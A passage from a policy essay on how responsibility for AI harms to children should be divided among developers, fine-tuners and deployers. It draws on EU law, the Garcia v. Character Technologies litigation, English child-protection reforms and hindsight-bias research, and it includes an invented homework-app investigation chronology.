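| Fine-tuner | Test the model before and after its own training; report what changed | No model-provider duties, because its training falls far below the line |
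| App deployer | Look for distress in the conversations and respond; withdraw the app if necessary | Make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI |
| App store | Confirm who makes the app; pass on the user's age range | Nothing comparable, although other EU laws regulate platforms |

The store is one example of a wider omission in the Act. CERRE (2025) noted that sites hosting large numbers of models have become influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the company that uploads it to such a site, not the site itself. Civitai and Hugging Face could delete the models that people had adapted to depict real women, but the rules for model providers would not have required them to.

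From 2 December 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Regardless of the amount of computing involved, a supplier breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable result that users can obtain without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could write a similar test for fine-tuners, based on whether they have weakened a model's safeguards and whether they checked for this. It would be harder to apply than a computing threshold, but it would address the risk directly.

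### When nobody has changed enough

Even a sensible division of duties can fail when the danger comes from how several products work together. CERRE illustrates this with an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk of dying or having major complications after surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. The third monitors patients on the ward and sounds the alarm sooner for those the first rated high-risk. The fourth uses the third's predictions to help allocate beds.

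The first company updates its system with data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The company had declared its plan for such updates in advance, so the update is probably not a "substantial modification" and does not require a new assessment. But the update slightly changes what the risk scores mean. The ward system, which its maker has not changed, still interprets them in the old way and may raise its alarms too late.

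Everyone in this hospital may have done what the rules required. It is hard to say which company should have prevented the harm, since none of them controls how the systems work together. The hospital comes closest to doing so because it connected the systems, but it cannot see inside any of them.

AI agents, which plan and take actions with little supervision, make such combinations harder to predict. An agent might end up doing a high-risk task, such as comparing job candidates, while pursuing a broader goal. Article 25 depends on identifying a person who changed the system's purpose, and CERRE points out that in such a case there may not be one.

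CERRE's paper suggests guidance on how to divide responsibility when systems interact, and perhaps a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. It also warns that if too many updates count as substantial, companies might avoid improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and they would benefit from a narrow definition of "substantial". The concern is still reasonable, because an update may fix a dangerous fault.

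### England's three partners

The AI Act gives each company a different task, whereas England's three safeguarding partners share one duty equally. Parliament created the partnership system in 2017, and by the end of September 2019 it had replaced the local safeguarding boards that each council had been required to set up.

The three bodies were equally responsible, which left it unclear who should act. In the 2023 edition of the national guidance, ministers therefore kept the shared duty but attached it to particular people, making the heads of the three bodies "lead safeguarding partners". Each head appoints a senior colleague to run the arrangements day to day, and one of those colleagues chairs the partnership.

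The next step is to bring front-line staff together. In 2022 the national Panel recommended specialist multi-agency units after its review of the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 provides for multi-agency child protection teams, which will include social workers, police officers, health professionals and people with experience in education. A police officer in such a team could check a family's record while a nurse looked up missed appointments. The council would remain the lead agency, with the legal duty to make enquiries, and the team would support it.

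An AI supply chain has nothing like this. The nearest equivalent would be a standing group of staff from the developer, fine-tuner and deployer who examined worrying conversations together. Companies could set one up by contract, but each would be wary of giving the others evidence of its own mistakes.

Shared duties seem to have closed some gaps in child protection. Criticism of poor information-pooling fell, and Munro tentatively credited joint procedures for the fall. This evidence is modest and comes from a biased sample.

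Southport is evidence against relying on shared duties. AR's threats reached the agencies in October 2019, within weeks of the deadline for the new partnerships, so nearly all the later referrals and closures happened while three bodies were jointly responsible for child protection arrangements in the area. Their shared duty did not lead anyone to notice that the danger to other children was missing from the agenda, though it did not cause the failure by itself, since child protection meetings had a different purpose.

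Sara Sharif's case fits neither side, because the duty to make enquiries clearly belonged to the council. Redrawing the boundaries between agencies would not have changed the council's decision in March 2023, although a police officer or nurse in the same team might have questioned it.

Researchers have no good way to measure the overall effect. The three-partner system applies throughout England, so they cannot compare areas that share the duty with areas that have a single owner. The multi-agency teams are too new to show whether they protect children better.

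Still, the cases suggest how each arrangement is likely to fail. Bodies that share a duty may each assume that another is acting. If the law instead divides the duty into parts, nobody has to deal with a risk that the law omits. A default rule would help with both problems. Whoever holds a case or a product would remain responsible for a risk until another body expressly accepted it. Under this rule, the mental health service in Southport could not have closed AR's case in March 2020 on the ground that it had nothing to add. It would first have had to find an agency willing to assess him.

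For AI products, the deployer should usually be responsible for any risk the law has not assigned, because it can stop selling the product. The developer would still have to test its model, and the fine-tuner would have to check its own changes. This would in large part restore the single owner, including the main weakness of that approach, since a small deployer may discover a risk that only the developer can fix.

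## The case for making every supplier liable for the whole loss

If the homework app harms a child, a careful division of duties may not help the family in court. The deployer may have closed down, and the developer and the fine-tuner may each blame the other's training. Supporters of joint and several liability would let the family recover its whole loss from any liable company and leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

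If every supplier were liable for the whole loss, legislators would not have to choose in advance which one should be responsible. They would still have to decide which companies can be liable at all, since a company that sold a sound component or only hosted the app may owe nothing.

### Who bears an insolvent company's share

Suppose a court values the family's loss at €1,000,000. It finds the model developer 50 per cent responsible, the app deployer 40 per cent and the fine-tuner 10 per cent. The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

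If each company owes only its own share, the family receives €600,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full €1,000,000 from either solvent company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. Nobody can recover the deployer's €400,000, so the companies also need a rule about who bears it.

| Rule | Developer finally pays | Fine-tuner finally pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
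| Each company owes its own share | €500,000 | €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Joint liability; the family sues the developer, which bears the gap | €900,000 | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Joint liability; the family sues the fine-tuner, which bears the gap | €500,000 | €500,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Joint liability; the two share the gap in proportion to their fault | €833,333 | €166,667 | €1,000,000 |

The argument for joint liability is that the family had no say in the dealings between the firms, while the developer and the fine-tuner did business with the deployer and could have checked its finances or insisted that it carry insurance. But the fine-tuner might be a small firm itself, and it might have to pay five times its share because another firm collapsed. Some American states compromise by imposing joint liability only on defendants above a certain share of the fault, often half. If the threshold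 were "more than half", the family in this example would again recover only €600,000.

### The EU treats software as a product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, adopts joint and several liability for defective products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet.

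Several kinds of company can be liable:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, including a company that sells it under its own name
- the maker of a defective component, if the manufacturer built the component into the product or agreed to its inclusion, and it made the product defective
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market
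- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or failing them the firm that stores and ships the product
- a distributor, if the injured person cannot identify any of these companies and the distributor does not name one within a month of being asked

The last rule deals with makers who are hard to trace. The BBC tried to find the maker of My Baby Bunny and failed. In the EU, a shop that could not say where such a toy came from could be liable for it. An online marketplace could be liable in the same way only if its presentation of the toy would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a seller under its control, was the supplier. A marketplace that clearly names a third-party seller would probably not be liable.

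The homework app's deployer is the manufacturer and the model is a component, so the model's developer could be liable too. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or the deployer's instructions. It might argue that missing a hint of distress is tolerable in a general-purpose model and became dangerous only when the deployer offered the model to children.

Under the Directive, where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a fine-tuner's modification is substantial if it changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, the Directive does not measure modifications by computing power, so fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards could meet this test however little computing it takes.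 If the developer authorised the fine-tuning, however, the modification may count as within the developer's control, which would make it hard for the developer to avoid liability for the result.

Software that volunteers develop and give away outside any commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company alone is liable for the defects.

None of these companies can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. A company that has paid may pursue the others under national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the Directive. But customers of a small software firm may agree in advance not to pursue it. In the example above, such an agreement could protect the fine-tuner from the deployer without reducing what the family could recover.

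The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. By the end of the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more had draft legislation, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A family in a state that misses the deadline cannot sue a company under the Directive itself. It has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

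### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to hold a supplier liable for another company's chatbot was a lawsuit from Florida. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that imitated fictional people, in April 2023. He became deeply attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed him withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google.

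Garcia's case against Google, which had not sold the app, depended on the history of the technology. According to her complaint, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with specialised computing, and in August 2024 it agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

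Google asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the claims against it. In its *Order* of 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let them proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the order allowed Garcia to try to prove them but made no finding about what Google did.

Conway described two routes by which Florida law can make a component's manufacturer liable for harm from the finished product:

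1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The manufacturer took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing. Conway thought this supported the claim that Google had helped to integrate its models into the app. It would not have been enough to allege only that Character Technologies used techniques similar to those Google had already made public. Conway contrasted this case with an earlier one about a company that designed car seats in collaboration with the carmaker. The court there had found no substantial participation, because most components are designed to work inside some finished product.

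Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of its models. The claim also requires assistance beyond ordinary business services, and Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

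Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's outputs were speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstates this when it describes Conway as concluding that chatbot outputs are not speech.

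A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google's statement was right or who was liable.

The ruling is therefore weak support for suing model developers in general. Google's alleged ties to the app's maker were unusually close, and an ordinary developer that supplies thousands of customers on standard terms could say it took no part in integrating its model into their products. The second route also gives developers a reason to avoid getting involved in customers' products. A developer that helps a toy company test a talking bear may be more exposed to liability than one that sells the company access without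 asking how it will use the model.

Winning against Google might also have been worth less than it seemed, because Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence and product claims in 2006. If a jury had found Google 10 per cent responsible as a component maker, Google would ordinarily have owed only 10 per cent of the damages. Component liability can bring a rich supplier into the case, but whether it must also pay an insolvent supplier's share depends on a separate rule.

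### Character.AI runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlement, which made the example of the insolvent 40 per cent share less hypothetical. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) describes court filings that mention possible liabilities from lawsuits, but the app was also very expensive to run, and in August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

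Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). A buyer on those terms generally does not inherit lawsuits over what the seller did. People with claims have to seek payment from whatever the sale brings in, alongside the other creditors.

There may not be much money. The winning bid for the app and its models was worth over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That cash and Disney's bid total about $45 million, or roughly five months of the company's losses.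 A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Families were still suing Character.AI at the time of the auction. Whether they are paid at all could depend on whether another company is liable for the whole loss. That liability may differ between users. Bot Mutiny, citing a report by 404 Media, notes that Character.AI had cut costs by adapting downloadable models instead of developing its own. A child who used the app after that change may have been talking to a model whose original developer had no dealings with the company.

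### California and Congress

American legislators have made it easier to sue AI companies but have said little about how those companies should divide the damages. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. Defendants therefore can't use one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability as a legal defence. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others in the supply chain were at fault.

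Under California law since 1986, defendants have been jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. California courts have made an exception for companies in the chain of distribution of the same defective product, which remain jointly liable for all damages. A family whose child died would have few economic losses, so each company's liability would depend largely on whether a court treated the AI app as a product.

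The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle that question nationally. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that uses someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with those companies.

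Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed nearly the opposite three months earlier. Her RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish enough about how their models work. She reasoned that a professional who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for using it. That may suit a hospital, but not a homework app used by a twelve-year-old, who lacks a professional's understanding of the tool's limits.

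### Will suppliers leave?

Suppliers that face the whole loss may stop supplying, as happened with medical implants. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales, and it stopped supplying material for permanent implants. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

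Model developers could react the same way, by refusing customers who make products for children. Sometimes that would be a good result. It would have kept OpenAI's model out of Kumma, for example. But a developer that cannot tell a careful tutoring firm from a careless toy maker may refuse both, or train its model to avoid every personal subject.

Defenders of joint liability can answer that DuPont was in a weaker position than a model developer. It earned very little from the implants and could not monitor or repair them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for problems, correct the model and charge riskier customers more. The comparison with DuPont fits much better when the developer has published its model for download.

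Developers may also push the cost onto smaller firms by contract. A developer with strong bargaining power can require the homework app's maker to reimburse it for any damages. The family can still collect from the developer, but the app's maker ultimately pays. This protects the developer only while the app's maker has money, so a developer that may owe the whole loss has good reason to find out who its customers are and whether they carry insurance.

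Contracts can also require suppliers to share information. Reed Smith advises businesses to use their supply agreements to secure access to whatever they would need to defend a claim under the Directive. For a deployer, that would include the developer's test results, which the AI Act does not clearly entitle it to see.

### Proof, and payment after the harm

A family still has to prove that a defect caused the harm, which is harder with a chatbot than with a faulty brake. Sewell Setzer's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and a defendant would have argued that his illness, or something else in his life, caused his death. Jurors who know the outcome may overestimate how foreseeable it was.

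The EU Directive makes claims somewhat easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes its product was defective. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the presumptions easier to obtain, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that wording.

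Disclosure cannot recover conversations that a company has already deleted, however, even if it deleted them to protect children's privacy.

The Directive also limits compensation to certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A woman whose face appears in fake sexual images may have no claim if she suffers humiliation but no diagnosable illness. Kumma's owners would have had no claim either, because none of its known conversations injured a child. The bear was dangerous the whole time it was on sale, but liability rules could have influenced FoloToy only if it feared a future lawsuit.

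That fear does influence some companies, especially those with assets to lose, so joint liability gives the richest supplier a good reason to police the rest. It has little effect on a seller that can disappear and return under another name. It also did not produce an explanation of Sewell Setzer's death, since the settlement compensated his mother without a public finding about what Google and Character.AI had known or which of them could have prevented his death.

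## The case for investigating the system before blaming anyone

Child-death inquiries publish the kind of explanation that the settlement with Megan Garcia did not provide. But Munro (2005) argues in *Improving practice* that these inquiries usually end too early. Once investigators find that a social worker broke a rule, they tend to treat that as the reason the child died. In a systems investigation, they would go on to ask why breaking the rule seemed sensible and whether a colleague in the same office would have done the same.

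### Where investigators stop

Investigators can always ask what caused the last cause they found, so something has to make them stop. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whom Munro cites, identified three reasons they do. They may have found a way to prevent a repeat. They may lack time, money or cooperative witnesses. Most often, they reach something abnormal but familiar, such as a skipped procedure, that feels like an explanation.

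In child protection, the familiar explanation is usually a professional's mistake. Laming wrote that he remained "amazed" that nobody in the key agencies had followed fairly straightforward procedures in Victoria Climbié's case. Munro points out that Laming presented his amazement as a conclusion, when it should have prompted another question.

She gives the example of a medical report that a hospital faxed to Victoria's social worker and that came out smudged. Laming's inquiry criticised the social worker for not getting a clean copy. The social worker later explained that nineteen pages were smudged and that she had deciphered the covering letter, which wrongly said the doctors had no child protection concerns. She had never handled an abuse investigation before. She had nineteen families on her caseload, seven more than the staff handbook allowed, and in 211 days she had received thirty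 minutes of supervision, from a manager who was developing a serious mental illness.

Munro doesn't entirely excuse Victoria's social worker, who could have found out what the other pages of the fax said. Munro also thought the practice in the case was worse than in any other inquiry report since 1973. Haringey dismissed the social worker, and later dismissed staff after the death of the toddler known as Baby P, but dismissing staff doesn't fix a faulty fax machine or reduce the next person's caseload.

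Inquiries usually prescribe blame, more detailed procedures and closer monitoring. All three were already common when Victoria died, and Munro complains that Laming did not ask why they had failed. These remedies can also create new problems. She cites research in which extra administration had cut the share of social workers' time spent with families from 30 to 11 per cent. In another study, staff filled in a decision-making form after making the decision, to justify it. Her best example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. The control room had more than 600 alarm lights, each useful on its own, but so many flashed together that the operators could not make sense of them.

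Blame also makes errors harder to find. Munro (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, argues that staff who expect punishment hide their mistakes and choose whatever is easiest to defend. They may remove a child from home "just in case", or refer the family to another agency so that the risk becomes someone else's. The closures and hand-offs in Southport look rather like this, but they can be explained without fear of blame, since many of the cases did fall outside the receiving agency's remit.

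### What people think they would have known

Investigators also know the outcome, and this changes how they interpret the events that led to it. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established the idea.

Fischhoff had students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told the ending. Four other groups were each told that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of them received a false ending. Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent.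 Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in every one, people who had been told an outcome thought it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this much more relevant than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Someone reading a dead child's file may likewise give a missed appointment more weight because they know the child died.

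Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the average gap fell only to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who had not been told the ending, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant. The guessing task resembles the job of an inquiry chair, who has to work out what a social worker could have seen at the time.

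Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one that succeeded, with 890 participants, and two that failed. But other experiments, some of them about legal negligence, also provide evidence for hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that had built a drawbridge. Some decided in advance whether the risk of a flood justified paying someone to operate the bridge through the winter. Others acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not paying for an operator. According to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 per cent of those judging in advance wanted the operator, but 56.9 per cent of the jurors thought the city should have hired one. The judge warned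 some of the jurors about hindsight and told them to consider how else things might have turned out, but this made no significant difference.

Professional judges can also show hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges with at most eight years' experience. Those who knew that harm had followed thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias results from careful thought, because people who try hard to explain an outcome concentrate on the facts that fit it. If so, a longer and more thorough inquiry could make the bias worse.

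Two studies come closer to child protection. In *I Knew It All Along* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), 526 undergraduates read a story about a person who might be a child molester. Those who learned the outcome overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues), 52 psychology students and 49 professionals rated a released prisoner's risk of reoffending. Learning that he had gone on to commit a violent offence raised the students' ratings but had no significant effect on the professionals' ratings. Telling the students to disregard the outcome counteracted the bias, contrary to Fischhoff's result. The professionals were divided among three conditions, one with only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on them. Neither experiment tested social workers reviewing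 a real death.

### Judging a decision without its outcome

In 2010 a new government asked Munro to review child protection in England. She was not investigating a particular death, so she was under less pressure to promise that nothing similar would happen again. *What can psychiatry learn from the Munro Review of Child Protection?* (Cohen, 2016), an editorial by a psychiatrist, describes her 2011 final report as an attempt to find out what helps professionals make the best judgements they can. Munro concluded that successive rules and targets had made staff defensive and left them less time to think. She recommended less national guidance, fewer standard timescales, better supervision, and a systems approach to reviewing serious cases.

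Cohen reports that some commentators feared ministers would use the review as cover for withdrawing money from public services, and that others noticed social workers became anxious when they had fewer procedures to rely on. Cohen also reports that, after years of following rules, there may have been too few experienced supervisors to teach anyone to use judgement.

Munro's 2018 article offers nine principles for judging decisions made under uncertainty, which she adapted from police guidance after discussions with social workers. Several of them are instructions to whoever reviews a case:

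- Judge how well someone made the decision, not how it turned out.
- Take account of the time, information, workload and supervision the person had.
- Compare the person with others of similar rank and experience.
- Apply the standards of the time, not those in force when the review takes place.
- Study decisions that went well, because there are many more of them.

She wants a "just" culture rather than a blame-free one, and thinks wilful or malicious behaviour deserves blame. She presents the principles as a basis for discussion and does not claim to have shown that they make children safer.

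After Liam Johnson died in London in 1989, his MP demanded a public inquiry and said the death proved that something had gone very wrong. The inquiry found that nobody could have predicted the death and that no professional deserved blame. A quarter of the reports in Munro's 1999 study reached similar conclusions about predictability.

*Focus on what went wrong isn't making child protection safer* (Mills, May 2026) goes further than Munro. Mills, a retired social worker and researcher, argues that there is no evidence that decades of inquiries have made any child safer, and that researchers should study ordinary practice instead. He would drop the planned Child Protection Authority unless ministers rethink it. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but he offers no evidence that the reflective, blame-free learning he would put in place of inquiries has made children safer either.

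### Five steps after an AI harm

It is difficult to turn an ordinary inquiry into a systems investigation later. Munro and Fish (2015), in *Hear no evil, see no evil*, tried this with two cases from Australia's royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions. The hearings had not asked staff enough about why their choices had seemed right to them, so Munro and Fish had to call their own explanations speculative. An investigator who wants such answers about an AI product should therefore ask from the start. The child protection literature suggests five steps:

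1. Establish what each company knew on each date.
2. Ask why its choice looked sensible to the people who made it.
3. Look for similar warnings that came to nothing.
4. Ask what the contract, the price or the deadline rewarded.
5. Only then name faults.

Suppose the twelve-year-old who told his homework app he was frightened to go home is badly injured there three weeks later. A newspaper reports that the app ignored his plea for help. The investigator begins with a chronology. The app and the chronology's dates and figures are invented.

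| Date | Company | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Model developer | The model had missed hints of distress in 18 of 60 long test conversations | Warned customers, in general terms, that the model is less reliable in long conversations |
| 12 May | Fine-tuner | The general warning; good results from its own tests, all of them short | Delivered a model trained to keep pupils on task |
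| 1 September | App deployer | The fine-tuner's results | Launched the app with a filter for words such as "frightened" and a part-time worker to read whatever it flagged |
| 22 September | App deployer | The filter had flagged 1,200 conversations, and in six of them a child might have been in danger | Switched off the filter and ended the worker's contract |
| 14 October | App deployer | Nothing, because nobody was reading the logs that held the boy's messages | Nothing |

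The chronology shows that nobody at the deployer saw the boy's messages on 14 October, so nobody there ignored him. The investigation needs to explain the decision to switch off the filter three weeks earlier.

The manager who made that decision had reasons. Of the flagged conversations, 99.5 per cent were false alarms about exams, football injuries and ghost stories. Munro and Fish warn that staff who deal with many false alarms become cynical about them, and that seems to have happened here. The developer can also defend itself. Its testers recorded 140 weaknesses in the same version of the model, most of which have never hurt anyone, so the finding about distress did not stand out on 3 March as it does now.

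Examining warnings that came to nothing is the best protection against hindsight because it replaces an imagined alternative with real cases, but it doesn't always help the company. The part-time worker needed about two minutes for each flagged conversation, or 40 hours for all of them. The deployer was therefore finding one child who might be in danger for every seven hours of review, which is very little work.

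Incentives were also part of the system. The deployer had promised its investors a lower cost per pupil, and it had skipped tests of long conversations to launch in time for the new school year. The fine-tuner's fee depended on how many pupils finished their exercises, so it had a financial incentive to train the model to return to the fractions. The developer's standard contract made detailed test results confidential.

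The investigator can now name faults, and the deployer's is the most serious. It stopped checking, and put nothing in the filter's place, even though its own figures showed that checking worked. A good test for hindsight is whether this would have been wrong even if the boy had never come to harm, and it would have been. The developer knew that the fine-tuner worked with schools and should have sent it the specific finding. Whether the fine-tuner was at fault depends partly on whether similar firms test long conversations. The investigator should also report that the part-time worker and the developer's testers did their jobs.

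The filter might not have protected the boy. It would have caught the word "frightened", but the worker would still have had to recognise the danger and the council would have had to act within three weeks.

### Who would investigate

None of the three companies could carry out those steps alone, because each would need the others' records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argue that incident reports drawn mostly from public information cannot explain why an agent did harm. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators of the homework app would have needed the same records, along with the contracts.

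*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) examines how other safety-critical industries report incidents. It treats what happens after a report as a separate design choice. This matters because a government can require reports without giving anyone the job of finding causes.

Recent laws have mostly dealt with incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws are aimed at catastrophic risks from large developers, so they would almost certainly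 not cover the boy's injury, and neither the fine-tuner nor the deployer would have to report anything.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an investigation. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident and investigate it. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. But the provider would be investigating itself. Like the other high-risk rules, this one is not yet in force, and it probably would not cover the homework app.

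An independent body would need powers that cover the whole supply chain, including small firms that have closed down. It would also have to choose its cases. Air accident investigators can examine every airliner crash because there are few of them, but a body that tried to examine every harmful chatbot conversation would soon have too many cases to tell which ones mattered. It would do better to investigate a small number of serious harms, plus some near misses and some cases where a company caught the problem in time.

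### Companies profit from the risk

Munro developed her argument about people who earn nothing from cutting corners. Victoria's social worker did not profit from her excessive caseload, but the homework app's deployer saved money by switching off the filter, and its managers might have been rewarded for it. Almost any profitable decision looks sensible to the person who profits, so an investigator who stops at "it made sense at the time" is still stopping too early.

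Looking at incentives partly answers this objection. When a council's budget is tight, its staff have to work within it, but a company's owners often choose its budget, launch date and fee structure, so a tight budget can be grounds for blaming them. A systems investigation of a company should therefore often move blame up from the employee who missed a problem to the executive who decided not to have anyone check for it.

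Munro's comparison with peers also works less well for companies, because a whole industry may be careless. A 1932 American case concerned two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Their owners had not provided reliable radios, which would have warned the crews, and argued that few other tug owners did. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, reasoning that an entire trade may have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, if no educational fine-tuner tests long conversations, an investigator learns something about the industry but could still find the firm at fault.

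Still, the threat of blame can make companies defensive too. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that auditors who expect judges to be biased by hindsight will probably check more than is worthwhile. Capping their liability, or punishing only gross negligence, generally does not solve the problem. A deployer with the same expectation might flag every mention of fear and send the results to the local council, whose staff would have to find the six serious cases among the 1,200.

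### Families who want someone to answer

Munro describes the public reaction to a child's death as a search for a scapegoat, which is unfair to many bereaved families. They may want an explanation, an apology, a penalty and a change in practice, and they have good reasons for each. An account of contracts and deadlines can sound to them like a claim that nobody did anything wrong. Investigations are also slow. The Southport Inquiry published its first report in 2026, well over a year after the attack.

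A regulator can suspend the homework app on the first day without deciding who was at fault, just as an airline can ground an aircraft. The investigator can also give the family the chronology as soon as it is reliable. Neither step holds anyone to account, but supporters of systems investigation usually reply that another body should do that. They point to aviation, where safety investigators look for causes and leave liability to the courts.

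Aviation does separate the two jobs, though less completely than the reply suggests. Under the international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. American law bars lawyers in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but lets them use its investigators' factual reports. English courts are more permissive. In 2014 the Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger killed in a vintage biplane rely on the official accident report when suing the pilot. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing eleven people, the High Court let the police have the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to safety investigators.

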